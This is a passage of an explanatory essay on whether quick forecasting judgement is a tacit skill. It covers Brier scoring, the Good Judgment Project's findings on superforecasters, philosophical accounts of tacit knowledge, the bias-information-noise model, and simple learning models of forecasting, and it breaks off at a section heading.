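# Tacit skill in forecasting: why some people's quick judgements are better, and whether that skill can be taught or written down

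## What an off-the-cuff forecast is and what it means for skill to be tacit

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely a future event is. Some forecasters use an explicit model, a stated procedure (a formula, a breakdown of the question into parts, a rule) that another person could follow to reach the same forecast. Others forecast off the cuff, giving a probability within seconds or minutes without new research or a written model. Some people's quick judgements are better than others', and those who do well often cannot say how they do it. Philosophers and sociologists call such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person uses it successfully but cannot fully put it into words. Working forecasters tend to assume that good forecasting draws on some knowledge of this kind. Hickman, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, describes good forecasting as a balance of "math,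 expertise, and…vibes" in the essay *How Not To Predict The Future*.

In an invented example, a colleague at a January meeting asks Ruth and Karim for the odds that a shaky coalition government falls by the end of June. Ruth says 35%. She explains that about one in four comparable coalitions has fallen within a given half-year, and she thinks this one's recent loss of a junior partner adds ten points. Karim says 60%. When Ruth asks why, he replies that the prime minister looks finished. She names three prime ministers who looked just as finished and stayed on for years. Karim has no answer, but he doesn't change his number. Yet over the 200 earlier questions they both answered, Karim's probabilities were closer to what happened.

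Anyone who heard only the conversation would back Ruth, but seeing the two track records would make them lean towards Karim and want to know what he is doing and whether Ruth could learn it.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of how close a forecast came to what happened is the Brier score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score, which Brier devised at the US Weather Bureau for forecasts of rain. In its simplest form, the score for one question is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the government falls, Karim's 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it survives, he scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Ruth's 35% scores about 0.42 if the government falls and about 0.12 if it survives. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Confident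 mistakes are penalised heavily, so a forecast of 90% for something that never happens scores 0.81.

Whatever happens in June, one of the two forecasters will look wiser, but a single result is very weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster's record is the average over many questions.

Squaring the error punishes big misses and also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The forecaster's expected score is p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy is to report one's real belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster is honest, and only better knowledge of the event can reduce it.

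Some studies report Brier scores that are twice as large because they use Brier's original formula. It adds up a squared gap for each possible outcome, "falls" and "survives" alike, so scores on a yes-or-no question run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula, so a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Both versions rank forecasters identically on yes-or-no questions, but a reader comparing figures across studies has to halve the scores on the 0-to-2 scale. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) prints the original formula but mistakenly scores a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would stay in power as 0.16 or 0.36, when the formula gives 0.32 or 0.72.

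A score means little without a comparison, and the natural one is with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell wet days from dry ones would do best to say 30% every time, for an average score of 0.21 on the smaller scale. The actual forecasts averaged 0.095, and the difference is what the forecaster gained by telling the occasions apart. Nobody knows the 30% in advance, so Brier suggests estimating it from climate records. A forecaster who estimated 20% would have scored 0.22, which is only slightly worse. Ruth's "one in four" is also a base rate, but it depends on someone's judgement about which coalitions are comparable.

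Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more common when the forecast was higher, but the high forecasts were much too high. Good calibration alone is not very useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. So Karim may have a better average because he attaches more realistic numbers to the same impressions that Ruth has, or because he is better at telling which unpopular governments will fall.

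### The tournament behind much of the evidence

Weather forecasters have long received scores for their forecasts, but political analysts mostly had none until a National Academy of Sciences report called for systematic tracking of the probabilities that US intelligence analysts routinely give. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, then set up a forecasting tournament in which five university-based groups competed. It ran from 2011 to 2015, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Over the four years, thousands of volunteers gave the project more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

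Many of the questions resembled the one about Ruth and Karim's coalition. An early one was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could build a good record by forecasting near-certainties. In the second year, a forecaster who gave every option equal odds would have scored 0.53 on the doubled scale.

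The project was also an experiment. It began with 2,246 people, who all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to different kinds of training, or none, and to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market. Participants were paid $150 for the first year regardless of accuracy, so their incentive to be right came from leader boards and pride. At the end of each year the top 2% became "superforecasters", and most of them kept their standing the next year.

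Two features of the design limit what we can learn from the tournament about Karim. First, the tournament, officially IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* programme, was mainly meant to draw out and combine the judgements of many analysts, rather than to explain how one good forecaster thinks. Second, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could read, argue, calculate and revise as often as they liked. A forecast was scored the same way whether it was a ten-second hunch or the result of an evening's work. The project therefore provides strong evidence on whether some people forecast better than others, but more indirect evidence on whether they do so off the cuff.

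### What makes knowledge tacit

The standard starting point is the remark in *The Tacit Dimension* by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example is the cyclist, who stays upright without being able to say how and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Forecasting looks more like another of his examples, recognising faces and diseases. Any description of a friend's face fits many strangers, yet we recognise the friend at a glance. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. A doctor attends to the disease and relies on numerous small signs, many of which the doctor never examines individually. Karim's "looks finished" may be a report of this kind. Ruth could easily refute it because it fits dozens of leaders who survived, but it may be a poor summary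 of what he is responding to.

Polanyi thought such knowledge could be at least partly uncovered. He notes that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill after the event, and that teachers can use the results. But he adds that a learner who has mastered these fragments must still discover the knack of combining them, and that a performer who concentrates on the fragments spoils the performance. If the second point applies to forecasting as well as cycling, requiring good intuitive forecasters to give reasons could make their forecasts worse, though this would need to be tested on forecasters.

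In everyday speech, knowing *that* something is so (that this coalition has lost a partner) differs from knowing *how* to do something (how to judge a coalition's chances). In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argues against the view that knowing how is only a form of knowing that. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly.

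Ryle argues that even a player who sincerely accepts a maxim has to see that it fits the position on the board and apply it sensibly. This is his reply to the objection that the opponent never "really" knew the maxims and had only learned the words. If seeing and applying required knowing further maxims, the player would have to apply those too, and so on without end. At some point he must simply be able to do it. In Ryle's view, people extract rules from good practice afterwards.

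Ryle says that one can always explain in principle, if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed. But he denies that having the explanation amounts to having the skill.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, cares less about what goes on in one person's head than about how knowledge travels between people. For Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, tacit knowledge is whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or so far do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He finds five kinds of thing under that heading, and all five have plausible counterparts in Karim:

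- *Concealed* knowledge is a trick of the trade that its owner keeps back, or has no room to print. Karim may have a friend in the ministry.
- *Mismatched salience* means that neither side knows what the other needs to hear. Ruth asks about opinion polls, while Karim watches which ministers have stopped giving interviews and assumes that everybody does.
- *Ostensive* knowledge is easy to show and hard to describe, as when Karim can hold up one resignation letter and say that the dangerous ones read like this.
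- *Unrecognised* knowledge is a habit whose importance its owner has not noticed. Perhaps Karim always rereads the deadline before he answers.
- *Uncognised* knowledge resembles a native speaker's grammar, which people use fluently without any idea of how they do it. Collins leaves open whether some of it is also *uncognisable*, beyond any possible explanation.

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* later regrouped tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. It includes secrets and things left unsaid because people misjudge what others need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living there. A political example would be a sense of which scandals a particular country's voters will forgive this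 year. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins holds that the relational and somatic kinds can in principle be explained, but that the collective kind cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. He also warns that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. Karim's sense that his judgement is "just a feel" is therefore poor evidence about which kind it is.

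### Four claims that people run together

Someone who calls Karim's skill tacit might mean any of these:

1. Karim cannot state his method.
2. Nobody could state it.
3. Somebody can state it, but reading the statement does not confer the skill.
4. Karim can pass it on without stating it.

Whether and how Karim's skill can be passed on depends on which of them is true. If Karim is merely inarticulate, a patient analyst could write the method down for him. If the trouble lies in the reading, a manual is possible, but novices will also need practice. If nobody could state the method, novices might still learn it by example. If they can't, an organisation can only look for more people like Karim.

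Whether Karim can state his method is a fact about Karim, and we can test it directly. He would write down everything he thinks he does, and several capable people would use the text to forecast new questions, so that we could see whether they arrive at his numbers. We could also compare the cues he names with the cues that actually move his forecasts. Polanyi cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary that made a similar comparison. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. If Karim failed the test, there could be several explanations. He may be hiding something, or he may lack the separate talents for abstracting, expressing and impressing that Ryle thinks good advice requires. A better interviewer might also get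 more out of him.

The claim that nobody could state the method is far stronger, and Karim's silence is no evidence for it. Failed attempts by skilled analysts would support it only weakly, since the next attempt might work. A single written procedure that reproduced Karim's forecasts on questions its author had never seen would refute it. A procedure that matched only his accuracy, in a different way, would leave his method unstated but much less necessary. Ryle rejects the claim in principle, Polanyi accepts that analysis can recover part of a skill, and Collins defends a similar claim only for collective knowledge, and only for the foreseeable future.

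Ryle's chess player supports the claim that reading is not enough, but a thought experiment cannot measure how far short readers fall. To measure that, a researcher could give the text to a random half of a group of novices, check that they had understood it, and score both halves on fresh questions. If the readers caught up with Karim, the claim would be refuted. If they improved but stalled well below him, the text might be incomplete, or they might be applying a complete text badly. One way to tell which is to have someone follow the text step by step, with no time limit. If that person's forecasts match Karim's, the text is complete and the novices lack the ability to use it quickly.

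The last claim, that skill can pass without words, could be tested by comparing novices who work beside Karim with novices who get the same hours of practice and the same scores without him. If those who worked beside him forecast better, that would support the claim, especially if they could not say what they had learned. The best-known support comes from Collins's work on laboratories, including an early study of how scientists learned to build a new laser. In the sapphire case, Western laboratories failed for some 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in the crystal, and a Glasgow group managed it in 1999 after long days at the bench with a physicist from Moscow. But the visits also convinced the Glasgow team that the Russian result was genuine, which gave them a reason to keep trying after months of failure. Working beside Karim could likewise improve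 a novice's forecasts by increasing their confidence or effort, without passing on any of his judgement.

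## How much forecasters differ and what the difference consists of

Karim's lead over Ruth matters only if it would last through another 200 questions. Such leads usually lasted in the Good Judgment Project. Kokotajlo, citing Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept that status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If accuracy were pure luck, the correlation would be close to 0, and only about 2% of superforecasters would keep their status.

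The 70% probably overstates how much skill an individual carries from year to year. If scores follow a bell curve and nothing else changes, a correlation of 0.65 implies that only about 27% of the top 2% will stay there. The others should regress toward the mean, because some of them owed their rank to good luck that doesn't repeat. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not regress in this way two years in a row. But the project had put them into teams with one another, and teamwork makes forecasters more accurate, so the 70% reflects both lasting skill and the help of excellent colleagues.

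People who worked alone provide cleaner evidence. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 project forecasters who never saw anyone else's predictions. They randomly split each person's questions in half and found a correlation of 0.75 between scores on the two halves, after adjusting for difficulty so that nobody gained by picking easy questions.

The skill is also fairly general. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 forecasters over two years and found that people who did well on one region, length or format of question tended to do well on the others. They also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters when only 25 questions had closed and each had attempted about 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average.

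### How many questions it takes to tell two people apart

Fifteen questions can separate two groups of a hundred because luck averages out within a group. They reveal much less about one person. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how the reliability of a test grows with its length, shows how much less:

rₙ = n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the correlation between people's results on two single questions, and rₙ is the correlation between their average results on two sets of n questions. The forecasters who worked alone answered 113 questions on average, so each half contained about 56. A correlation of 0.75 between the halves implies that r₁ is only about 0.05, so a forecaster's result on one question barely predicts their result on another. For sets of 15 questions, rₙ is about 0.44, and for sets of 200 it is about 0.91.

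Those figures describe how well a record sorts a whole crowd. Two particular people may be much closer together. Suppose that Karim's true advantage over Ruth is 0.02 in Brier score, and that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n questions, the standard error of the average difference (the typical amount by which luck throws it off) is 0.15/√n. A common standard of proof requires a gap of at least two standard errors:

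0.02 ≥ 2 × 0.15/√n, so √n ≥ 15 and n ≥ 225.

The forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study attempted an average of 121 questions in two years, so at their pace 225 questions would take nearly four years. Even with 225, luck would leave the observed gap below the threshold about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing it requires about 450 questions. Several questions about the same coalition also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, because their outcomes tend to be related. But a true advantage of 0.05 would need only 36 questions. The 200 questions that Ruth and Karim share are therefore plenty if his lead is 0.05, and slightly too few if it is 0.02.

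### What better forecasters have in common

Mellers and colleagues tested forecasters before the tournament and then recorded how they worked during it. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned only training and teamwork.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | 0.22 |
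| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

The researchers used a seven-item questionnaire to measure actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. The paper's text at one point gives a much higher correlation, 0.59, between political knowledge and accuracy, but in its table 0.59 is the correlation between the two years' knowledge tests.

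The link between intelligence and accuracy weakened over time. Scores on a test of pattern recognition correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have let lower scorers catch up, although the study did not test this directly. Intelligence also predicted accuracy in a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017 and assigned forecasters to research groups at random. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that tests of this kind were useful when a forecaster had little or no track record. As scored forecasts accumulated, past accuracy became the better guide to future accuracy.

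In Mellers and colleagues' data, ability, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). Adding training, teamwork, deliberation and updating raised the correlation to 0.64 and the share to 41%. Luck cannot explain all the rest, because roughly 88% of the variation in average scores was repeatable by the researchers' measure of internal consistency. Close to half of the variation was therefore repeatable but not explained by any of these factors.

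Some of that half surely reflects poor measurement rather than tacit skill. More than 85% of forecasters answered each numeracy question correctly, so the test could hardly distinguish between them, and the knowledge tests were only moderately reliable. The volunteers were also a narrow group. On a short test of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, they scored 2.10 out of 3, almost the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kokotajlo, crediting Carl Shulman, points out that intelligence probably matters more in the general population than it seems to in a sample with so few low scorers. Still, the results show that an employer couldn't find Karim with a set of tests and would have to compare people's forecasts with what happened.

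The size of people's revisions was a better clue to their accuracy than any test. Atanasov and colleagues measured the average size of each forecaster's revisions. The typical figure was 20 percentage points, while superforecasters working in teams averaged 11 and revised more often. Among people working alone, those who made larger revisions on one half of the questions tended to be less accurate on the other half, with a correlation of 0.45 between revision size and inaccuracy.

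### Missing the signs or reacting to the wrong ones

Statisticians can measure Karim's calibration separately from his ability to tell which governments will fall, because the Brier score breaks down like this:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

A Brier score can be split into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Atanasov and colleagues used this split to compare forecasters who made small, frequent revisions with those who made large, rare ones. On the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the first group scored 0.29 and the second 0.43. Better calibration accounted for about 0.02 of the gap and better discrimination for 0.12.

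A forecaster may discriminate poorly because they missed the signs, or because they saw them but also reacted to irrelevant things. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to distinguish these two causes. It introduces the model with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, for which the base rate is 0.25.

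Suppose forecasters must give the probability that two fair coin flips both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither flip should always answer 0.25. One who sees the first flip should answer 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These answers still average 0.25 but have a variance of 0.0625. Their covariance with the outcome, which measures how far the two move together, is also 0.0625, so all the variation in the answers comes from information.

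Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Without seeing a flip, they always answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. After seeing the first flip, they answer either 0 or 0.6, which averages 0.30. The forecaster is biased because both averages are above the base rate.

The last forecaster hears the results of two flips and doesn't realise that one of them comes from an unrelated coin. This person answers 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The answers average 0.25, so they are unbiased. Their variance is 0.1875 and their covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the noise is the difference, 0.125.

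The forecaster who sees nothing has an average Brier score of 0.1875, and the one who sees only the first flip averages 0.125. The noisy forecaster also knows the first flip but reacts to an irrelevant coin as well, and averages 0.25, a worse score than that of the forecaster who sees nothing.

### The model in symbols

Real events have no coins to inspect, so the model assumes a hidden quantity, Z*, which we can think of as the sum of every signal, past and future, for and against the event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Z* follows a bell curve with mean μ* and variance 1, so the base rate is Φ(μ*), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For example, a mean of −0.84 gives a base rate of 20%.

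The forecaster never observes Z*, only some of the signals, and forms a reading of them, Z₀. The three components compare this reading with the hidden quantity:

- Bias: μ₀ = E[Z₀] − E[Z*], the average amount by which the reading is too high or too low.
- Information: γ₀ = Cov(Z₀, Z*), the part of the reading's variation that moves with the outcome. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 would mean omniscience.
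- Noise: δ₀ = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z*), the variation that is left over.

The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(Z₀/√(1 − γ₀)). This formula rests on the strong assumption that forecasters know how much information they have but are unaware of their bias and noise. Without that assumption, the method could not distinguish noise from a lack of information. Someone who knew that their readings were noisy would move every forecast towards the base rate, and their forecasts would look exactly like those of a noise-free forecaster with less information, namely γ₀²/(γ₀ + δ₀).

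Dividing an improvement in Brier score among the three components takes care because the value of improving one depends on the state of the others. Satopää and colleagues imagine a forecaster with no information and so much noise that the answers swing at random between 0 and 1, which gives a Brier score of 0.5. Adding perfect information changes nothing while the noise remains. Removing the noise first lowers the score to 0.25, and adding perfect information then lowers it to 0. The researchers average over all possible orders, and so attribute 0.375 of the 0.5 improvement to removing noise and 0.125 to adding information.

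### What the model found in the tournament

Satopää and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, arranged so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They used the forecasts standing 30 days before each question closed. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The last three columns show how much each component contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the first group's expected score.

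| Comparison | Brier scores | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, untrained and trained | 0.21, 0.19 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Teams, untrained and trained | 0.18, 0.16 | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Untrained, individuals and teams | 0.22, 0.18 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Trained, individuals and teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
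| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% |

Untrained individuals scored 0.19, worse than the roughly 0.16 they would have scored by answering 20% every time, because change occurred on about 20% of the questions. Nobody knew that base rate in advance, but the comparison shows how much an average forecaster's reactions to the news can worsen their forecasts.

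Noise made the largest contribution in every row. The noise estimate was 1.02 for untrained individuals and 0.28 for superforecasters, and the bias estimates were 0.36 and −0.09 respectively. A bias of 0.36 is equivalent to treating a base rate of 20% as 32%, so untrained individuals expected too much change, while superforecasters expected very slightly too little. The estimated probability that superforecasters were really less biased is 0.90, compared with practically 1 for their lower noise and greater information.

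The training, about an hour of instruction in probability, worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although the project's designers had meant it to correct biases. It left individuals' information unchanged at 0.34. Satopää and colleagues suspect that trained forecasters got better at turning vague hunches into numbers, for instance by seeing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Teams reduced noise and bias and added information, which makes sense if teammates share news and challenge each other.

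The row comparing superforecasters with trained teams is the most useful for judging the people themselves, since both groups had training and colleagues. Noise is still the largest factor, at 16.9%. The comparison is imperfect because superforecasters had better colleagues.

The pattern was similar at other distances from the deadline, though bias mattered more early on and information mattered more towards the end. In the last ten days or so, superforecasters briefly became more biased than trained teams because they ruled out change too soon. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were exaggerating to try to finish first. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% improves the score by about 0.0025 when the event doesn't happen, and takes a large loss in the rare cases when it does. Honest forecasts give the best average score, but exaggerating can raise a forecaster's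 chance of finishing first.

### Steadiness and hidden insight

These results seem to make Karim's skill somewhat less mysterious. Perhaps he is just less easily swayed than Ruth and sees nothing that she misses. Satopää and colleagues lean towards this explanation, writing that "discipline may matter more than creativity here". *The Secret Ingredients of 'Superforecasting'*, Satopää's article for INSEAD Knowledge, also suggests that the superforecasters' edge may owe more to discipline than to innate wisdom.

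But superforecasters also had almost twice as much information as untrained individuals, 0.60 against 0.32. Information's small contribution in the table depends partly on how the model treats overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, because in their model people become overconfident by taking unreliable readings at face value. Suppose an untrained forecaster knew how unreliable her readings were and discounted them accordingly. By the formula γ₀²/(γ₀ + δ₀), her readings would then score 0.08 on the information scale, and a superforecaster's 0.41. Giving her a superforecaster's low noise would raise her score to 0.17. Giving her a superforecaster's information instead would raise it to 0.22. So among people who discount their readings properly, having more information matters at least as much as having less noise.

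Low noise may itself depend on tacit knowledge, because a forecaster has to recognise irrelevant signals in order to ignore them. Karim might ignore a minister's furious television interview that moves Ruth's forecast by ten points, and be unable to say why it doesn't count. The model would record this as low noise, but it would do the same if he had no special sense of relevance and just stayed close to the base rate. The two cases call for different teaching, because anyone can learn to stay near a base rate from a sentence of advice, whereas a sense of which interviews matter may take years to develop.

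The model also can't distinguish someone who answers the same question differently on different days from someone who consistently follows a mistaken theory. If the theory's predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, the variation it produces counts as noise. A researcher could separate the two by asking the same person the same question twice, weeks apart. The model produces only one set of estimates for each group, so it can't measure Karim's own noise either.

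Superforecasters were selected for their low Brier scores, and Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy forecasters could not have qualified. This selection guaranteed some difference in noise between superforecasters and others, but it didn't determine how large that difference would be relative to the differences in bias and information.

The researchers also accept that the noise term may include systematic effects that the model leaves out. They tested the model on simulated data with known answers, and in a pilot experiment where people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Some participants saw about twice as many rounds as the others, some saw a record with a few moves altered at random, and some saw a record whose errors only turned cooperation into betrayal. The model's estimates correctly showed the extra information in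 the first group, the noise in the second and the bias in the third.

The model fits the tournament data less closely. The contributions in the bottom row of the table add up to 46.6% of the untrained group's expected score, or about 0.12, so the fitted model implies a score of around 0.25 for people who actually scored 0.19. The components may well rank in the same order under a better-fitting model, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

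### First forecasts on their own

A forecast standing 30 days before the deadline may have been revised several times. The closest evidence on quick judgement comes from Atanasov and colleagues, who separately scored the first forecast on each question by each of the 515 people who worked alone.

Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate than others at first, but they were more accurate by the last forecast because they put in more effort, logging in more and opening more news links. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start. A forecaster whose typical revision was one standard deviation smaller than average had a first forecast about 0.12 standard deviations better, though this advantage shrank to 0.04 by the last forecast. People who made small revisions also scored higher on tests of reasoning, but they opened no more news links than others and logged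 in less often.

Small revisions seem to result from a good first forecast. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Advising Ruth to make smaller revisions would therefore not improve her first guesses. If intuitive skill exists, we would expect, roughly, that a few people start closer to the truth without any more visible work.

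Mellers and colleagues also refitted their analysis using only first forecasts, which removed the effect of updating. Intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and deliberation time were all still strongly associated with accuracy. People who took longer gave better first forecasts, so at least some of those forecasts involved deliberation.

It is unclear how long forecasters spent on each question. The paper's text gives an average of 3.60 minutes, but its table labels the figure as seconds, with a range from 2 to 4. The researchers took logarithms of the times before averaging them, so 3.6 may be a logarithm. The typical forecaster thought for about 37 seconds if it is a natural logarithm of seconds, or for more than an hour if it is a base-ten logarithm.

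## How people come to make accurate quick judgements

If some forecasters start closer to the truth without any more visible work, they must have learned something beforehand. The usual explanation is that they recognise the situation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier cases, and that knowledge provides the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is using the same kind of recognition as when she notices that a friend looks tired.

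Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Klein spent much of his studying people whose quick decisions were good. They mostly agreed, though they had expected not to. Both accept that chess masters can find a strong move at a glance because they have learned to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Klein found that fire crew commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. He had expected them to choose between two.

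If Karim's skill is of this kind, then when he considers a prime minister's troubles, the number that comes to mind reflects how similar cases turned out in the past, even if he recalls none of them.

### How outcomes change a judgement

A simple error-correction rule shows how this could happen:

change in cue weight = learning rate × (outcome − forecast) × cue

The cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its weight is the amount it adds to the forecast. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single outcome changes the weights.

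Suppose Karim starts from 20% for any shaky government. He adds 10 points if a coalition partner has left and 5 if the prime minister has stopped giving interviews. Both have happened, so he forecasts 35%. The government falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight changes by 0.1 × (1 − 0.35) × 1 = 0.065. The weight for the lost partner rises from 0.10 to 0.165, and the weight for the missing interviews from 0.05 to 0.115. His starting point works like a cue that is always present, so it rises from 0.20 to 0.265. The next time he meets this combination, he will forecast 54.5%. If the government had survived, each weight would have dropped by 0.035 and his next forecast would have been 24.5%. A cue that was absent, such as a lost budget vote, keeps its old weight.

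Karim can use these cues without knowing it. After seeing a hundred governments, he would have a weight for each cue and perhaps no memory of the cases he learned them from. He would have no reasons to give when Ruth asked for them, because he never stored any.

Karim can also learn something false from a single case. The missing interviews may have had nothing to do with the government's fall, but their weight in his judgement rose as much as the other sign's. Only more cases can correct this, as he sees leaders stop giving interviews and stay in power.

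A higher learning rate corrects mistakes faster but makes estimates noisier. Suppose a learner ignores all cues and only keeps a running estimate of a base rate that is really 20%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last six or seven cases determine half of the estimate, which varies around the true figure with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. At a rate of 0.02, the standard deviation is only about 4 points, but the learner needs 34 cases to correct half of an initial mistake. People who learn quickly from a few cases will therefore give noisy forecasts, which may be one source of the noise that Satopää and colleagues found in untrained forecasters.

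### Learning to predict basketball

Heit, Price and Bower (1994), in *A Model for Predicting the Outcomes of Basketball Games*, tested a rule of this kind on real results. They had 25 students at the University of Michigan predict 78 games among six professional teams from the 1989–90 season, presented in the order they were played. The researchers gave the teams invented names, such as the Piranhas and the Vipers, so that the students couldn't use what they already knew. For each game, a student predicted the winner and the winning margin, then saw the actual result.

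The researchers' model gives every team a strength, which starts at zero, and predicts that the margin will equal the difference between the two teams' strengths. After each game, a team's strength changes by

learning rate × (actual margin − predicted margin)

and its opponent's strength changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The learning rate that best matched the students began at 0.084. If two teams at zero meet and one wins by 10 points, their strengths become 0.84 and −0.84, so the model predicts a margin of about 1.7 points in a rematch. A team that loses by less than expected gains strength. The learning rate itself shrank by about 2.4% per game, so the model's opinions became harder to change as the season went on.

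The model's predicted margins had a correlation of 0.83 with the students' average predictions, and 0.89 in the second half of the season. In that half, the students' average and the professional predictions in the newspapers each picked the wrong winner in 10 of 38 games, although the professionals knew the real teams and players. The model was wrong in 8. In a second experiment, 25 other students predicted a different set of games and could see which team was playing at home. The professionals did best this time, with 7 wrong out of 34 games, compared with 12 for the students' average and 10 for the model.

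The comparison favours the students because averaging 25 people's predictions cancels much of their individual noise. In the second half of the first experiment, the average prediction correlated at 0.47 with the actual margins. Individual students' predictions correlated at only 0.18 on average, and one student's at −0.31. So after about 40 games most students had gained only a slight sense of who would win, and the model is a better description of what the group learned in common than of what any one student learned.

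Heit and colleagues also ran experiments with invented seasons. When a strong team began to lose halfway through, people gave more weight to its recent results, as the model does. They also gave teams credit for having faced strong opponents. But people in pilot studies found it hard to learn that a generally weak team regularly beat one particular strong team. If political learning works the same way, people may learn a leader's general strength fairly easily but struggle to learn the exceptions.

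People who make a judgement without stating a rule may still be following one that somebody else can write down. No student in the study supplied a formula, but a formula with two adjustable numbers reproduced most of the group's judgements.

### When experience teaches the right lesson

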